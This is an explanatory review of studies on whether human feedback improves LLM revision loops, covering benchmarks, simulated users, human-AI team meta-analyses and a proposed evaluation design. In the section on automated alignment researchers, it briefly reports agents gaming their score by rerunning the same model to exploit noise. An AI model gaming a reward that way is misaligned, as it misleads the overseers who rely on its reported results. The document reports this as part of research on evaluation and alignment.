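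The value of the bare complaint is harder to interpret because every answer contained an error. "Something is wrong" was therefore always true, and a program could have added it to every prompt. The prompt for revision without feedback asked the model to improve the answer but did not say it contained an error. In ordinary use many drafts are right, and a false complaint may lead the model to spoil them. A person's complaint is useful because she makes it only about bad answers. The experiment could not measure this benefit because it included no good answers.

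Still, chance does not explain the benefit of full feedback. With Gemini 3 Flash, 205 errors disappeared when the model had the feedback but not when it lacked it. The overall rates imply that about 20 disappeared only without the feedback.

#### Complaints from real conversations

Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,000 user complaints from real chatbot conversations. Feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B.

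Before the test, a model discarded about half of the complaints, keeping only those that would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan, the filter removes her reply because it supplies context about herself. The experiment therefore mainly tests users' ability to notice general faults, and we can learn little from it about private facts such as the applicant's quarrel over payroll.

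The measure of success is also weaker here. The judge decided whether each revision addressed the user's feedback, so a revision that used the feedback had an advantage even if the user was mistaken. This matters less for planted errors because the researchers knew the feedback was right.

Human annotators checked some of the judge's decisions. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.81 for planted errors but 0.24 for real conversations. The 19-point gain on real conversations is therefore based on decisions that people often disputed, and its true size could be quite different.

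### When the judge misses the correction

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also compared the revisions as many studies would, by showing an LLM judge the question and both revisions and asking which was better. The judge was again Gemini 3.1 Pro, but this time it was not given the feedback. Over all the planted errors, it chose the revision Gemini 3 Flash made without feedback in 37.8% of cases and the one made with feedback in 27.2%, and the rest were ties.

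Preferring the revision made without feedback is not necessarily a mistake, because both revisions had usually fixed the error and that one may have been better in other ways. The researchers therefore looked separately at the pairs in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error.

| Source of the problem and model that revised | Pairs | Judge chose the fixed answer | Judge chose the other | Tie |
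|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error, Gemini 3 Flash | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Planted error, Qwen3-8B | 574 | 80.8% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
| Real conversation, Gemini 3 Flash | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
| Real conversation, Qwen3-8B | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

The judge could spot planted errors when it compared the original answers with faulty versions that differed in only one place, choosing the original in 97% to 99% of cases. Two full revisions differ in many places, which makes a single wrong condition easy to overlook. The revisions made without feedback also had more changes to style and fewer to content, and a judge that misses the error may favor the better style.

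Errors that a model cannot fix on its own also seem harder for it to notice as a judge. When Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B, it chose the fixed answer 87.7% of the time if it had fixed the same error without feedback, but 72.2% if it had needed feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues speculate that user feedback contains something missing from the models' own knowledge. A simpler explanation is that subtle errors are harder both to fix and to notice. Either way, an LLM judge will tend to underestimate the benefit of human help on the items where the model most needs it, which could have happened in the interview study.

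The result for real conversations is less reliable than the 54.6% for planted errors, because the 215 pairs depend on the same disputed decisions about which revision had addressed the feedback. In some pairs, the judge may have been right to prefer the other revision. Human verdicts would show where this happened and could be used to correct for the judge's errors, but the annotators found the pairs too hard to compare because the answers were long and required expertise in many subjects.

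#### Another automated round

In an appendix to the study, the researchers test whether more computation could replace the feedback. They took revisions that Gemini 3 Flash had made without feedback and that had failed to fix the error, and had the model revise them again, both with the feedback and without it. In 123 cases, the second round fixed the error only with feedback. If these cases came from the 205 in the table, a second round without feedback left at least 60% of the 205 unfixed.

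This is useful evidence that feedback can succeed where one more automated round fails. But the appendix does not give the total number of errors the second automated round fixed, so we can't compare the two methods' success rates after the same number of rounds. One extra round also adds little compute, and a majority vote over many new answers might have found more of the errors. The judge preferred the results of the second automated round by 57.3% to 28.9%. In the 123 cases where only feedback had worked, it chose the right answer just 34.2% of the time.

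### Repairing an old answer or starting again

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had earlier reached a less favourable view of user feedback in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They found that complaints were common in two large collections of chatbot conversations, especially later in a conversation. They then had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to questions on which an older model had disappointed the user, once with the old answer and the complaint provided and once with only the original question.

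A reward model comparing the two versions rated the one with feedback higher in 48% of cases when its input included the complaint. Without the complaint, that figure fell to 19%, although the answers were the same. If a user asks for labels on the y-axis of a chart, a scorer that isn't given the request has little basis for rewarding the labels.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that biased evaluation explains the poor result. This plausibly explains the 19%, but it is a less plausible explanation for the 48%, because there the scorer had the user's complaint. Their own judge compared two revisions without the feedback, so they did not test whether including it would have corrected the judge's choices.

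The two studies also compare feedback with different alternatives. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment, both revisions started from the same faulty answer. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a better model wrote the version without feedback from scratch. More than half of the old answers in one collection came from Vicuna-13B, a fairly weak model from 2023, and keeping parts of such an answer may have lowered the quality of the revision as much as the feedback raised it. Feedback can therefore help a model repair a draft even if a better model would do as well by writing a new one.

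Liu and colleagues also used the new answers to train two small models. On MT-Bench, a set of short questions, training on answers that used feedback gave better results than training on answers written from scratch in three of four comparisons and equal results in the fourth. On WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex, it gave worse results in all four. This may be because the models learned from users' complaints to guess at unstated wishes, while WildBench scores depend on close attention to the prompt. Positive feedback could also be misleading, since some users praised answers that complied with harmful requests.

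### Checklists that reveal the marking scheme

With a checklist, researchers can control how much feedback a model gets about the faults in its answer. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) has 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria. GPT-4.1 checks the answer against each criterion, and the answer passes only if it meets them all.

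Each model wrote an answer and could revise it up to four times. In self-refinement, the models received no feedback and decided when to stop. In guided refinement, they received feedback after each attempt on which criteria the answer had failed. Lee and colleagues also gave two models the complete checklist without saying which criteria the answer had failed.

| Answers that met every criterion | First attempt | Self-refinement | Complete checklist | List of failed criteria |
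|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 75.8% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | not tested | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | not tested | 98.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | not tested | 30.1% |

Giving a model the complete checklist is like running an automated loop with a person's facts supplied as text. The model sees the examiner's criteria but still has to judge whether its answer meets each one. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the checklist accounted for 44.5 of the 63.4 points between self-refinement and guided refinement, and learning which criteria had failed accounted for the other 18.9. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 43.6 and 21.5 points. So for these two models, about two-thirds of the benefit came from information that someone could have put in the initial prompt.

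Guided refinement should be read as an upper limit on what a person could add, because the feedback identified which checklist criteria the model had missed and the same checklist was used to score its next attempt. A real adviser knows only some of the criteria and may care about things the checklist leaves out. Most of the checklists were also derived from reference answers, so some criteria may have revealed part of the solution.

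Lee and colleagues tested a more realistic case in which the models received feedback on only half of the criteria. The models handled the faults the feedback mentioned well but made little progress on the rest. If the applicant tells the model that the quarrel was about payroll but doesn't notice that the answer has no ending, the next revision may well still lack one.

The self-refinement results fit the small gains that Stav and colleagues found on expert-level questions. But the effect varied by subject, and in law self-refinement raised Claude Opus 4.1's score by 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 5.0. Most models stopped after three or four attempts on average, even though most of their answers still failed. More rounds would not necessarily have helped, since models that continued for longer tended to score lower.

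### Simulated users who know missing facts

In the experiments described so far, the simulated person only reacts to a finished answer. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead has 397 tasks in which an AI agent can consult a simulated user while it works. The tasks cover customer service for shops, airlines and telephone companies, as well as programming, research and bargaining. In one task, a customer asks for the cheapest flight the next day. An agent working alone kept her in business class and failed. An agent that could consult her asked about the cabin, learned that she wanted economy, and succeeded.

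Five models attempted every task alone and with a partner. The partner, played by GPT-4.1, could answer questions, comment on drafts and approve or refuse actions when the agent asked. With the six kinds of task weighted equally, working with the partner raised the success rate by an average of 8.4 points across the five models. GPT-4.1's success rate rose by 16.9 points, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell by 0.2 points.

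On programming tasks, the user took 41% of the steps in the interaction with Llama, so a lack of contact does not explain the agent's performance. It delivered a relevant result on only 36% of those tasks. On research tasks, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4 usually delivered a proposal but consulted the user relatively little, and it solved none of the 30 tasks, alone or with a partner. All five models were more than a year old when the study appeared, so current agents may make better use of a partner.

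#### A gain built into the tasks

Part of the average gain follows from how Wu and colleagues designed the tasks. In 107 of them, the main difficulty is that the user knows facts that the agent can't observe. In another 114, the user has requirements that the instructions leave out. Together, these tasks make up 56% of the benchmark. An agent with a partner can ask for the missing information, which an agent working alone has to guess.

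The comparison is still useful, because an agent has to recognise that something is missing, ask for it and act on the reply. But it doesn't measure how much a partner would help with ordinary work, where such gaps may be more or less common. The main comparison also has no agent that works alone with the hidden facts in its prompt, so we can't separate the value of the facts from the value of the conversation.

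The partner's personality also affected the results. Wu and colleagues wrote three personalities for the simulated user in each domain, all with the same facts and permissions. GPT-4.1's success rate varied between these personalities by 21.8 points on programming tasks, 33.4 points on research and 63.0 points on bargaining. The variation on programming tasks was larger than the whole gain from having a partner, which was 13.0 points. Studies that each simulate a single personality could reach very different conclusions depending on the one they choose. GPT-4.1 also played the user, was the default judge of the results and was the agent that gained most. It may have been unusually good at interpreting a user played by the same model.

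#### Rescued tasks

Wu and colleagues also report a "rescue rate": of the tasks an agent failed alone, the share it solved with a partner. For GPT-4.1, this averaged 28.1%. The partner cannot be credited with all of these successes, because another attempt alone would also have solved some of the tasks, again through regression to the mean. If an agent has a 40% chance of solving each task on any attempt, a second attempt alone will solve about 40% of the tasks it failed the first time.

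A rescue rate also does not count tasks that the agent solved alone but failed with a partner. DeepSeek-V3 solved 6 of 30 research tasks alone and 6 of 30 with a partner, yet its rescue rate was 25%. These figures imply that, with a partner, it solved six tasks it had failed alone and failed all six it had solved alone.

Wu and colleagues ran each task only once per condition. They used temperature 0, but some random variation may remain. The partner condition also changes the prompt, which could lead the agent to try a different solution. Rerunning the failed tasks without a partner would show how many the agent solves simply by trying again.

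A separate test with GPT-4.1 suggests why this control is needed. On tasks in which the user had hidden facts, the agent recovered 48% of its earlier failures when it could only ask questions, 44% when it could only get comments on its work, and 33% when it could only ask the user to approve or take over an action. A refusal can reveal some information, but the last figure is surprisingly high for tasks that seemed to require a missing fact. Some of those recoveries may have been lucky second attempts.

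The comparison across all tasks is more convincing. For GPT-4.1, the published rates imply that the partner turned 73 failures into successes and 22 successes into failures, a split far too uneven to be due to chance. The net gain was 51 tasks, or about 13 points. This is lower than the 16.9 points above because each task counts equally here.

#### Help before the agent asks

In a further experiment, the user volunteered prepared information at a fixed point instead of waiting for a question. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 52.2% to 63.5% on programming tasks and from 66.7% to 70.0% on research tasks. With the change, 27 tasks went from failure to success and 13 went from success to failure (exact McNemar test, p = 0.04).

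Nearly all the benefit was in programming, where 19 tasks that had failed now succeeded and 6 that had succeeded now failed. In research, the counts were 8 and 7, so there is no evidence of a gain. Wu and colleagues attribute the losses to information that came too early, repeated what the agent knew or distracted it. Some of the 40 changes in outcome may again be ordinary variation between runs. A plausible advantage of volunteering information is that it can help agents that don't realise when they should ask, like those in ProSoftArena.

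Approval had its clearest effect on 35 tasks with actions that require the user's permission. The agent never took such an action without permission when it could only ask the user for approval, but it avoided unauthorised actions on just 51% of the tasks when it could only ask questions. This difference too follows partly from the design, because an agent that cannot get approval can comply only by not taking the action.

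### When the value of a person's help is known

A stricter test would include cases where the person has nothing to add, so any apparent benefit must have another cause. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Takes the Lead?*, built a maze game with this property. An AI agent and a person each control one figure, and they win as soon as either figure reaches the exit. The agent sees the whole maze, while the person sees only the nearby part. Only one figure can move per turn, and the agent decides whether to move its own or give the turn to the person, with or without a suggested direction.

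If the agent's figure is *a* moves from the exit and the person's is *h* moves away, the agent alone needs at least *a* turns, while the team needs at least min(*a*, *h*). The person can therefore save at most *a* − min(*a*, *h*) turns. In a third of the games, the agent started seven moves away and the person five, so the person could save two turns. In the others, the person started as far away as the agent or two moves farther, and could save none.

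The table shows how often each agent gave the person the first turn.

| | Agent closer | Equal distance | Person closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

In a separate test without a partner, the first three models solved 98% to 100% of the mazes, while Command R solved 22%. The stronger models thus involved the person mainly when doing so could save turns. Command R involved the person more often but showed no such pattern. It would have looked like the best collaborator in a study that reported only how often each agent consulted the person.

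When the person was closer, teams with GPT-5.6 Sol took an average of 5.45 turns. The agent alone would have needed at least seven, so these teams saved at least 1.55 of the two turns available. Teams with Qwen 3.8 27B saved at least 1.82. Command A+ gave the person the first turn almost as often, but its teams averaged 6.78 turns, counting unfinished games as ten. It was worse at giving directions, and only 82% of those it proposed when the person was closer led towards the exit, compared with 98% when the distances were equal.

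The human players were four of the researchers, who each played 120 games and presumably knew what the study was about. Li and colleagues treat the results as descriptive because there were so few players and models. The maze also leaves out most of what people contribute in other tasks, since the person knew less about the route than the agent did and could help only by starting closer to the exit.

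The same design could test whether missing facts explain the gain. Researchers could give a simulated applicant a detail missing from the prompt for some interview questions and only details already in the prompt for others. If her replies raised the ratings equally in both cases, the missing facts could not explain the gain.

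## Evidence from human–AI teams and from systems in use

In experiments with planted errors and simulated users, researchers decide who gets help and what the help contains, whereas people in ordinary work decide this for themselves. Few studies of human–AI teams are designed to compare two ways of refining a draft. These studies cover many more people and tasks than the controlled experiments, but it is harder to tell from them what the person contributed.

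### Teams and the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. To put accuracy, error rates and quality on one scale, the paper used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

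Teams did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse on average than whichever partner was better alone.

| Experiments | Team minus the better partner (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

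In decision tasks, participants chose from a fixed set of options. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, which is closer to revising a draft. Teams did significantly better on creation tasks than on decision tasks, but only 34 results came from creation tasks, and the gain over the better partner on those tasks could be zero.

The last two rows show that adding a person to an AI helped, on average, when the person was better at the task than the AI, and hurt when the person was worse. When the person was better, the team outperformed the person by 0.46, and so outperformed the AI by more. When the AI was better, adding a person had an effect of −0.54.

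Vaccaro and colleagues describe a research group that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People classifying bird photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. This was lower than the AI's accuracy alone, so they must have overruled it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

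In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Most of the AI systems were not generative, and the "AI alone" condition was not a refinement loop with extra compute. The results are therefore better evidence about human judgement than about the value of human input to a refinement loop.

The choice of baseline also makes teams look slightly worse than they are. Suppose that the person, the AI and the team are equally good, and that the average score for each partner alone has a standard error of 0.2 standard deviations. The higher of those two scores will overestimate the true score by about 0.11 on average, so the team will seem to lose by that much. This can't explain a loss of 0.54, but it could account for part of the overall −0.23.

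#### The same question with generative AI

The losses may also have depended on older technology. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no clear gain or loss among its studies from 2022 and 2023. However, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found a loss again when they repeated the analysis for generative AI. They used AI agents to find the papers and extract the results, and checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. Teams did better than people alone by 0.53 but worse than the better partner alone by 0.35 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced the loss to 0.20.

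Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9%, included a measurement of the AI alone. The rest can't show whether people help AI, though they can show that AI helps people. Both analyses also excluded experiments that didn't measure people alone, which rules out studies that only compare an agent with the same agent plus a reviewer. That is the comparison that matters to a company deciding whether to pay for the reviewer.

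On creation tasks, people and generative AI performed about equally well alone, while on decision tasks the AI was clearly ahead. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss this difference only in terms of how much AI helps people, so the small gain on creation tasks in the 2024 analysis still lacks confirmation with generative AI. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task (p = 0.031). This finding needs further testing because the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

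#### Whether people can learn when to trust the AI

Participants in most of these experiments had little chance to become good reviewers. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

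Teams outperformed the better partner by an estimated 0.12 with feedback and fell short by 0.17 without it, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The contrast was larger in experiments where the AI also explained its output. Teams in those experiments did 0.30 better than the better partner with feedback and 0.31 worse without it, but the 0.30 estimate is based on only 24 results.

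None of the experiments varied feedback while holding everything else constant, so this is again a comparison between studies that may differ in other ways. But if Berger and colleagues are right, a reviewer who never learns how the drafts she approved turned out may remain a poor judge of drafts, however many she approves.

#### Fewer false alarms

Comparing a human–AI team with a model on a single measure can miss what the person contributes. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. Human reviewers working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone, but reported fewer that did not exist. Current models may raise fewer false alarms, which would leave reviewers less to correct.

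### Experts and agents with the same files

*Workspace-Bench 1.0* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with people who were free to use agents. The researchers built mock file systems for five office jobs, the largest with 11,020 files, and wrote tasks that depend on finding and combining the right files. One task is to write a global product strategy based on nine files about markets, products and logistics. An LLM judge checked each result against yes-or-no criteria, about 19 per task.

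On a subset of 100 tasks, 20 experts with access to agents met 80.7% of the criteria. The best agent working alone, GLM-5.1 in the DeepAgent framework, met nearly 60%. The average for 15 combinations of model and framework was 45.1%.

The experts received only the instructions and files that the agents also had, so private information does not explain the gap, though better judgement might. The agents failed mostly by leaving out important content or making reasoning errors, and their average score fell from 51.4% on easy tasks to 35.7% on hard ones, while the experts' score held roughly steady. But the comparison does not include experts working without agents or hold time or cost equal. The experts may have done much of the work themselves, as they may also have when they took over from agents in ProSoftArena.

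Part of the gap could also come from choosing among agents' results. Tang and colleagues list the scores of 28 combinations of model and framework on five hard tasks with a total of 104 criteria. GLM-5.1 in DeepAgent met 62 of them, or 60%. On a task about a strategy meeting, it met none of the 25 criteria, while the same model in a different framework met 21. Someone who picked the best of the 28 results for each task would have met 94 of the 104 criteria, or 90%.

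Nobody could choose that well without seeing the marking scheme, and five tasks picked as illustrations may not be typical. An expert could still gain a lot by noticing that an agent had produced nothing useful and trying another, but a program could often do the same. A fairer automated baseline would run several agents on each task and have a judge choose among the results.

### Agents against researchers' ideas

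In a study of AI safety research, the agents did better. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, out of small language models. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the research literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and saw its score on three to five tests. The score was based on how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour the method closed. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

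For comparison, 28 researchers who had published on these problems had up to eight hours each to develop ideas. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the scores. The agents refined theirs in a loop with outside feedback. They also tried about 150 methods per problem, compared with about four human ideas. If human and agent ideas were equally good on average, with normally distributed scores, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average and the best of four about 1.0.

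Some of that advantage would be real, because a longer search can find a better method, and some would be luck in the scoring. In 26 of 1,601 cases, an agent tried to exploit this luck by running the same model again. But luck does not fully explain the agents' results, since the top method for each problem also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

The time the agents took to beat the human ideas better indicates how much the extra attempts mattered. On four of the seven problems, at least one human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. The agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat the best of these ideas. If they worked at a steady pace over the full 48 hours, they tried about 27 methods in that time, several times as many as the researchers had proposed. On the other three problems, no human idea met that standard, so the agents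 had little to beat.

Comparing the agents and researchers at equal cost favours the agents more than comparing them at an equal number of attempts. The researchers were paid $150 an hour, so one researcher's eight-hour day cost $1,200. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model calls, so five agents running for 48 hours cost about $960, plus the cost of the processors. The agents could test about 150 methods for roughly the price of that one day of a researcher's work.

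#### Starting from a human idea

Chen and colleagues also ran a comparison closer to refinement with and without human input. The agents started from one of the researchers' ideas in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30, on the same problems and models. Both sets of runs reached similar scores, and the researchers conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced people on such problems.

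That conclusion applies only to guidance given as an initial idea that the agents could later abandon. Nobody criticised their methods or answered questions while they worked. All the agents had also read the relevant literature, which may have covered much of what the researchers could suggest. In a separate test on flattery, removing the literature review reduced the score from 29.4% to 20.7%. This is weak evidence because there was only one run of each kind, but it is consistent with written sources replacing some of what a person would add.

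People had also done much of the judging in advance by choosing the problems and checking examples from each test by hand. The agents then received a score for every attempt. The agents in Workspace-Bench had no such score to improve, which may help explain why experts did better there. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had earlier reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents beat human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. But Chen and colleagues warn that success on problems with measurable outcomes may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to check.

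### When people step in

Records of everyday use avoid the artificial setting of a benchmark, but they rarely show what would have happened without human input. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were running 3.1 working days of coding-agent time for every working day of human time. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those an AI classifier judged successful over six months involved at least one human intervention.

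eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reported that these tasks "required" an intervention. OpenAI encourages this reading by writing that agents still need significant human steering to succeed. But the fact that a person intervened does not show that the task would have failed otherwise.

In a hypothetical set of 100 routine tasks and 100 hard ones, an agent working alone completes 90% of the routine tasks and 30% of the hard ones. A researcher expects trouble with the hard tasks, so she intervenes in 80 of them and in only 10 of the routine ones. The table shows the results in two scenarios. In the first, her interventions have no effect. In the second, they raise the success rate on those 80 hard tasks from 30% to 50% without causing failures in any that would have succeeded without her.

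| | Interventions do nothing | Interventions help on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with an intervention | 33 of 90 (37%) | 49 of 90 (54%) |
| Success rate without one | 87 of 110 (79%) | 87 of 110 (79%) |
| Successful hard tasks that involved an intervention | 24 of 30 (80%) | 40 of 46 (87%) |
| Successful hard tasks that would otherwise have failed | 0 of 30 (0%) | 16 of 46 (35%) |

When the interventions have no effect, the first two rows make them look harmful and the third makes them look almost essential. Even when they help, tasks with an intervention still have worse results than tasks without one, and the share of successful hard tasks that involved an intervention barely changes.

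Comparing only the hard tasks with one another would solve the problem in this example, because only difficulty influenced the researcher's decision to intervene. In practice, people also intervene when they see an agent going wrong. Suppose the agent would fail 70 of the 100 hard tasks without help, and the researcher intervenes in 60 of those 70 and rescues 20. The success rate is then 33% with an intervention and 75% without one, even though all 20 tasks that succeeded with an intervention would have failed without it. Interventions occurred in 40% of the successes, half the share in the example where they had no effect.

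OpenAI's figure therefore does not show how much the interventions helped. If 55% of the successful tasks involved an intervention, anywhere from none to 55% of the successes could have depended on one. OpenAI's text does not give the intervention rate for failed tasks, and even that rate would not be enough to measure the effect, because the failed tasks were probably harder.

Long tasks also give people more opportunities to intervene. If a researcher has a 10% chance of sending a message during each hour of a run, whether or not the agent needs help, she will intervene at least once in 57% of eight-hour runs but in only 10% of one-hour runs. A higher intervention rate on longer tasks does not by itself show that agents depend more on people as the work gets harder, though that may well be true.

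The selection of tasks could also raise the figure. The analysis covers only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish. It can count a success if a user writes that the code now works, but the outcome may remain uncertain if she accepts the result without replying. Tasks in which people said more to the agent could therefore be overrepresented.

OpenAI also does not separate the kinds of intervention. A researcher might tell the agent where a missing file is, point out a mistake in its analysis or change her mind about what she wants. The first supplies context and the second supplies judgement, while the third may have nothing to do with the agent's abilities. Success rates generally rose between January and July. Researchers also delegated longer and more high-level tasks over that period, so a steady need for intervention would not mean that the agents had stopped improving.

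A task that an agent completes without intervention can still depend heavily on human input. People at OpenAI continue to set research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a very small part of what the agents write. A researcher who spends an hour writing precise instructions may never have to step in, and the records will then show no intervention.

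## How to design a paired evaluation

Suppose a university careers service wants to know whether its coaches should help a model revise applicants' interview answers. A coach might improve an answer by supplying facts about the applicant, judging the drafts, or both. The difference matters because an applicant could type the facts into a form, whereas judging drafts would take a coach's time on every answer.

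The researchers start with 210 applicants whose short answers to "tell me about a conflict at work" failed a first rating. Each applicant spends 15 minutes telling an interviewer what happened, and the interviewer writes down the facts, such as a payroll update, weekend testing and a three-day delay.

In the experiment, a coach works with the model in place of the applicant, so the researchers can control whether the coach knows the facts by giving or withholding the record. An applicant already knows the facts. If she chose a draft about payroll over one about a product launch, her choice would reveal a fact as well as a preference. The drawback of using a coach is that an applicant who reads a draft may remember something she didn't tell the interviewer, and a coach can't. The service could check for this later by having some applicants revise their own answers.

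### Seven versions of each answer

The model reads each starting draft and writes eight questions about it, such as what the quarrel was about and how it ended. Every arm that involves revision includes these questions, even if nobody answers them. Otherwise, an apparent benefit from the facts in the answers might come from the questions themselves, as it could have in the interview study. These arms also share the same model, three rounds of revision, the model's own criticism and an instruction not to invent details.

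| Arm | What the model receives besides its own criticism | Answers that pass (made-up figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged draft | no revision, only a second rating | 20% |
| Closed loop | nothing | 50% |
| Tool-assisted loop | a search of the applicant's old emails and project notes | 58% |
| Informed automated arm | a coach's replies to the eight questions, as text | 66% |
| Coach supplies facts | live replies from a coach who has the record but doesn't see the drafts | 67% |
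| Coach judges | criticism from a coach who sees the drafts but not the record | 56% |
| Coach does both | live replies and criticism from a coach who has the record | 78% |

An answer passes if a recruiter would advance the candidate and a checker finds no false or unsupported claims. Coaches acting as judges may point out weaknesses and choose between drafts, but they may not rewrite the text, because the result would then reflect their writing.

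The informed automated arm receives the coach's replies for the same answer from the arm where she gave both replies and criticism. An assistant who doesn't know the purpose of the study removes any criticism from the replies, and removes any new facts from the criticism before the model sees it, so that both arms contain the same facts.

### What each comparison measures

The informed automated arm's pass rate is 16 points higher than the closed loop's. The two arms differ only in the coach's replies, so the information accounts for the gain.

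Researchers can also look for such information in existing records of decisions. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) compares the best score attainable using both human and AI decisions with the best attainable using the AI's alone. In one of its studies, human decisions added information to those of every AI model tested. This comparison can show that people have information a model lacks, but researchers still need an experiment to find out whether a refinement loop can use it.

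A small gain in the informed arm could mean that the facts don't matter or that the model ignored them. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers should count how many of the eight replies appear correctly in the final answer. They should do the same for the tool-assisted loop, and also record which facts its searches found. In the table, searching produces 8 of the 16 points that the coach's replies produce. The other 8 may come from facts that nobody wrote down, or from facts in the files that the loop failed to find or use.

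There are two estimates of the benefit of judgement. Without the facts, a coach's criticism raises the pass rate from 50% to 56%. With them, it raises the rate from 67% to 78%. The interaction is the difference between these gains, or 5 points. Judgement might help more when the facts are available because the model can then respond to "this is too vague" with a true detail, instead of inventing one or leaving the answer vague.

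The interaction is hard to measure because it combines the random errors of four arms. If the two estimates of the gain from judgement have independent errors, their difference has twice the standard error of their average. A study just large enough to detect an average gain of 12 points could therefore detect only an interaction of about 24 points or more.

Comparing the arm in which the coach supplies only facts with the informed automated arm tests whether live replies work better than the same information given as text. Here the difference is 1 point. A large difference would mean that the timing or wording of the coach's replies mattered. Judgement alone would then not explain the 12-point advantage over the informed arm when the coach supplies both facts and judgement.

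#### Scoring noise

All 210 starting drafts failed their first rating, but 20% passed when someone rated them again without revision. Revision therefore accounts for 30 points of the closed loop's 50-point gain.

The researchers can also run the closed loop twice and compare the results as if they came from different methods. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes such a "null test" on two samples from the same model. If the analysis often finds a difference, the analysis is faulty. The paper's method also includes positive controls, in which the effect is known to exist. The careers service could remove a crucial sentence from some good answers and check that the evaluation detects the improvement when the loop restores it.

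### Costs and stopping rules

A coach's session lasts six minutes on average and costs $4 at $40 an hour. One run of the loop costs $0.05, so the same money would pay for about 80 more runs. The service should therefore also test the informed loop with more compute, by running it several times and having an LLM judge pick the best result.

| Method (made-up figures) | Cost per answer | Coach's time | Answers that pass |
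|---|---|---|---|
| Informed loop, one run | $0.05 | none | 66% |
| Informed loop, best of 8 runs | $0.40 | none | 70% |
| Informed loop, best of 81 runs | $4.05 | none | 71% |
| Coach does both, one run | $4.05 | 6 minutes | 78% |

At equal cost, the coach's advantage falls from 12 points to 7. A graph of pass rate against cost would also show that the automated gains nearly stop after eight runs. If the coach's point is above the automated curve at the same cost, her time is worth buying at that price. But if the service places a lower value on each successful answer, it might still prefer eight automated runs.

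These figures leave out the 15 minutes that the applicant and the interviewer each spent on the record. That time is the same for both methods in this table, but it adds to their totals in any comparison with the closed loop. Elapsed time may matter too. Many automated runs can run in parallel and finish in minutes, while a coach may not be free until the next day.

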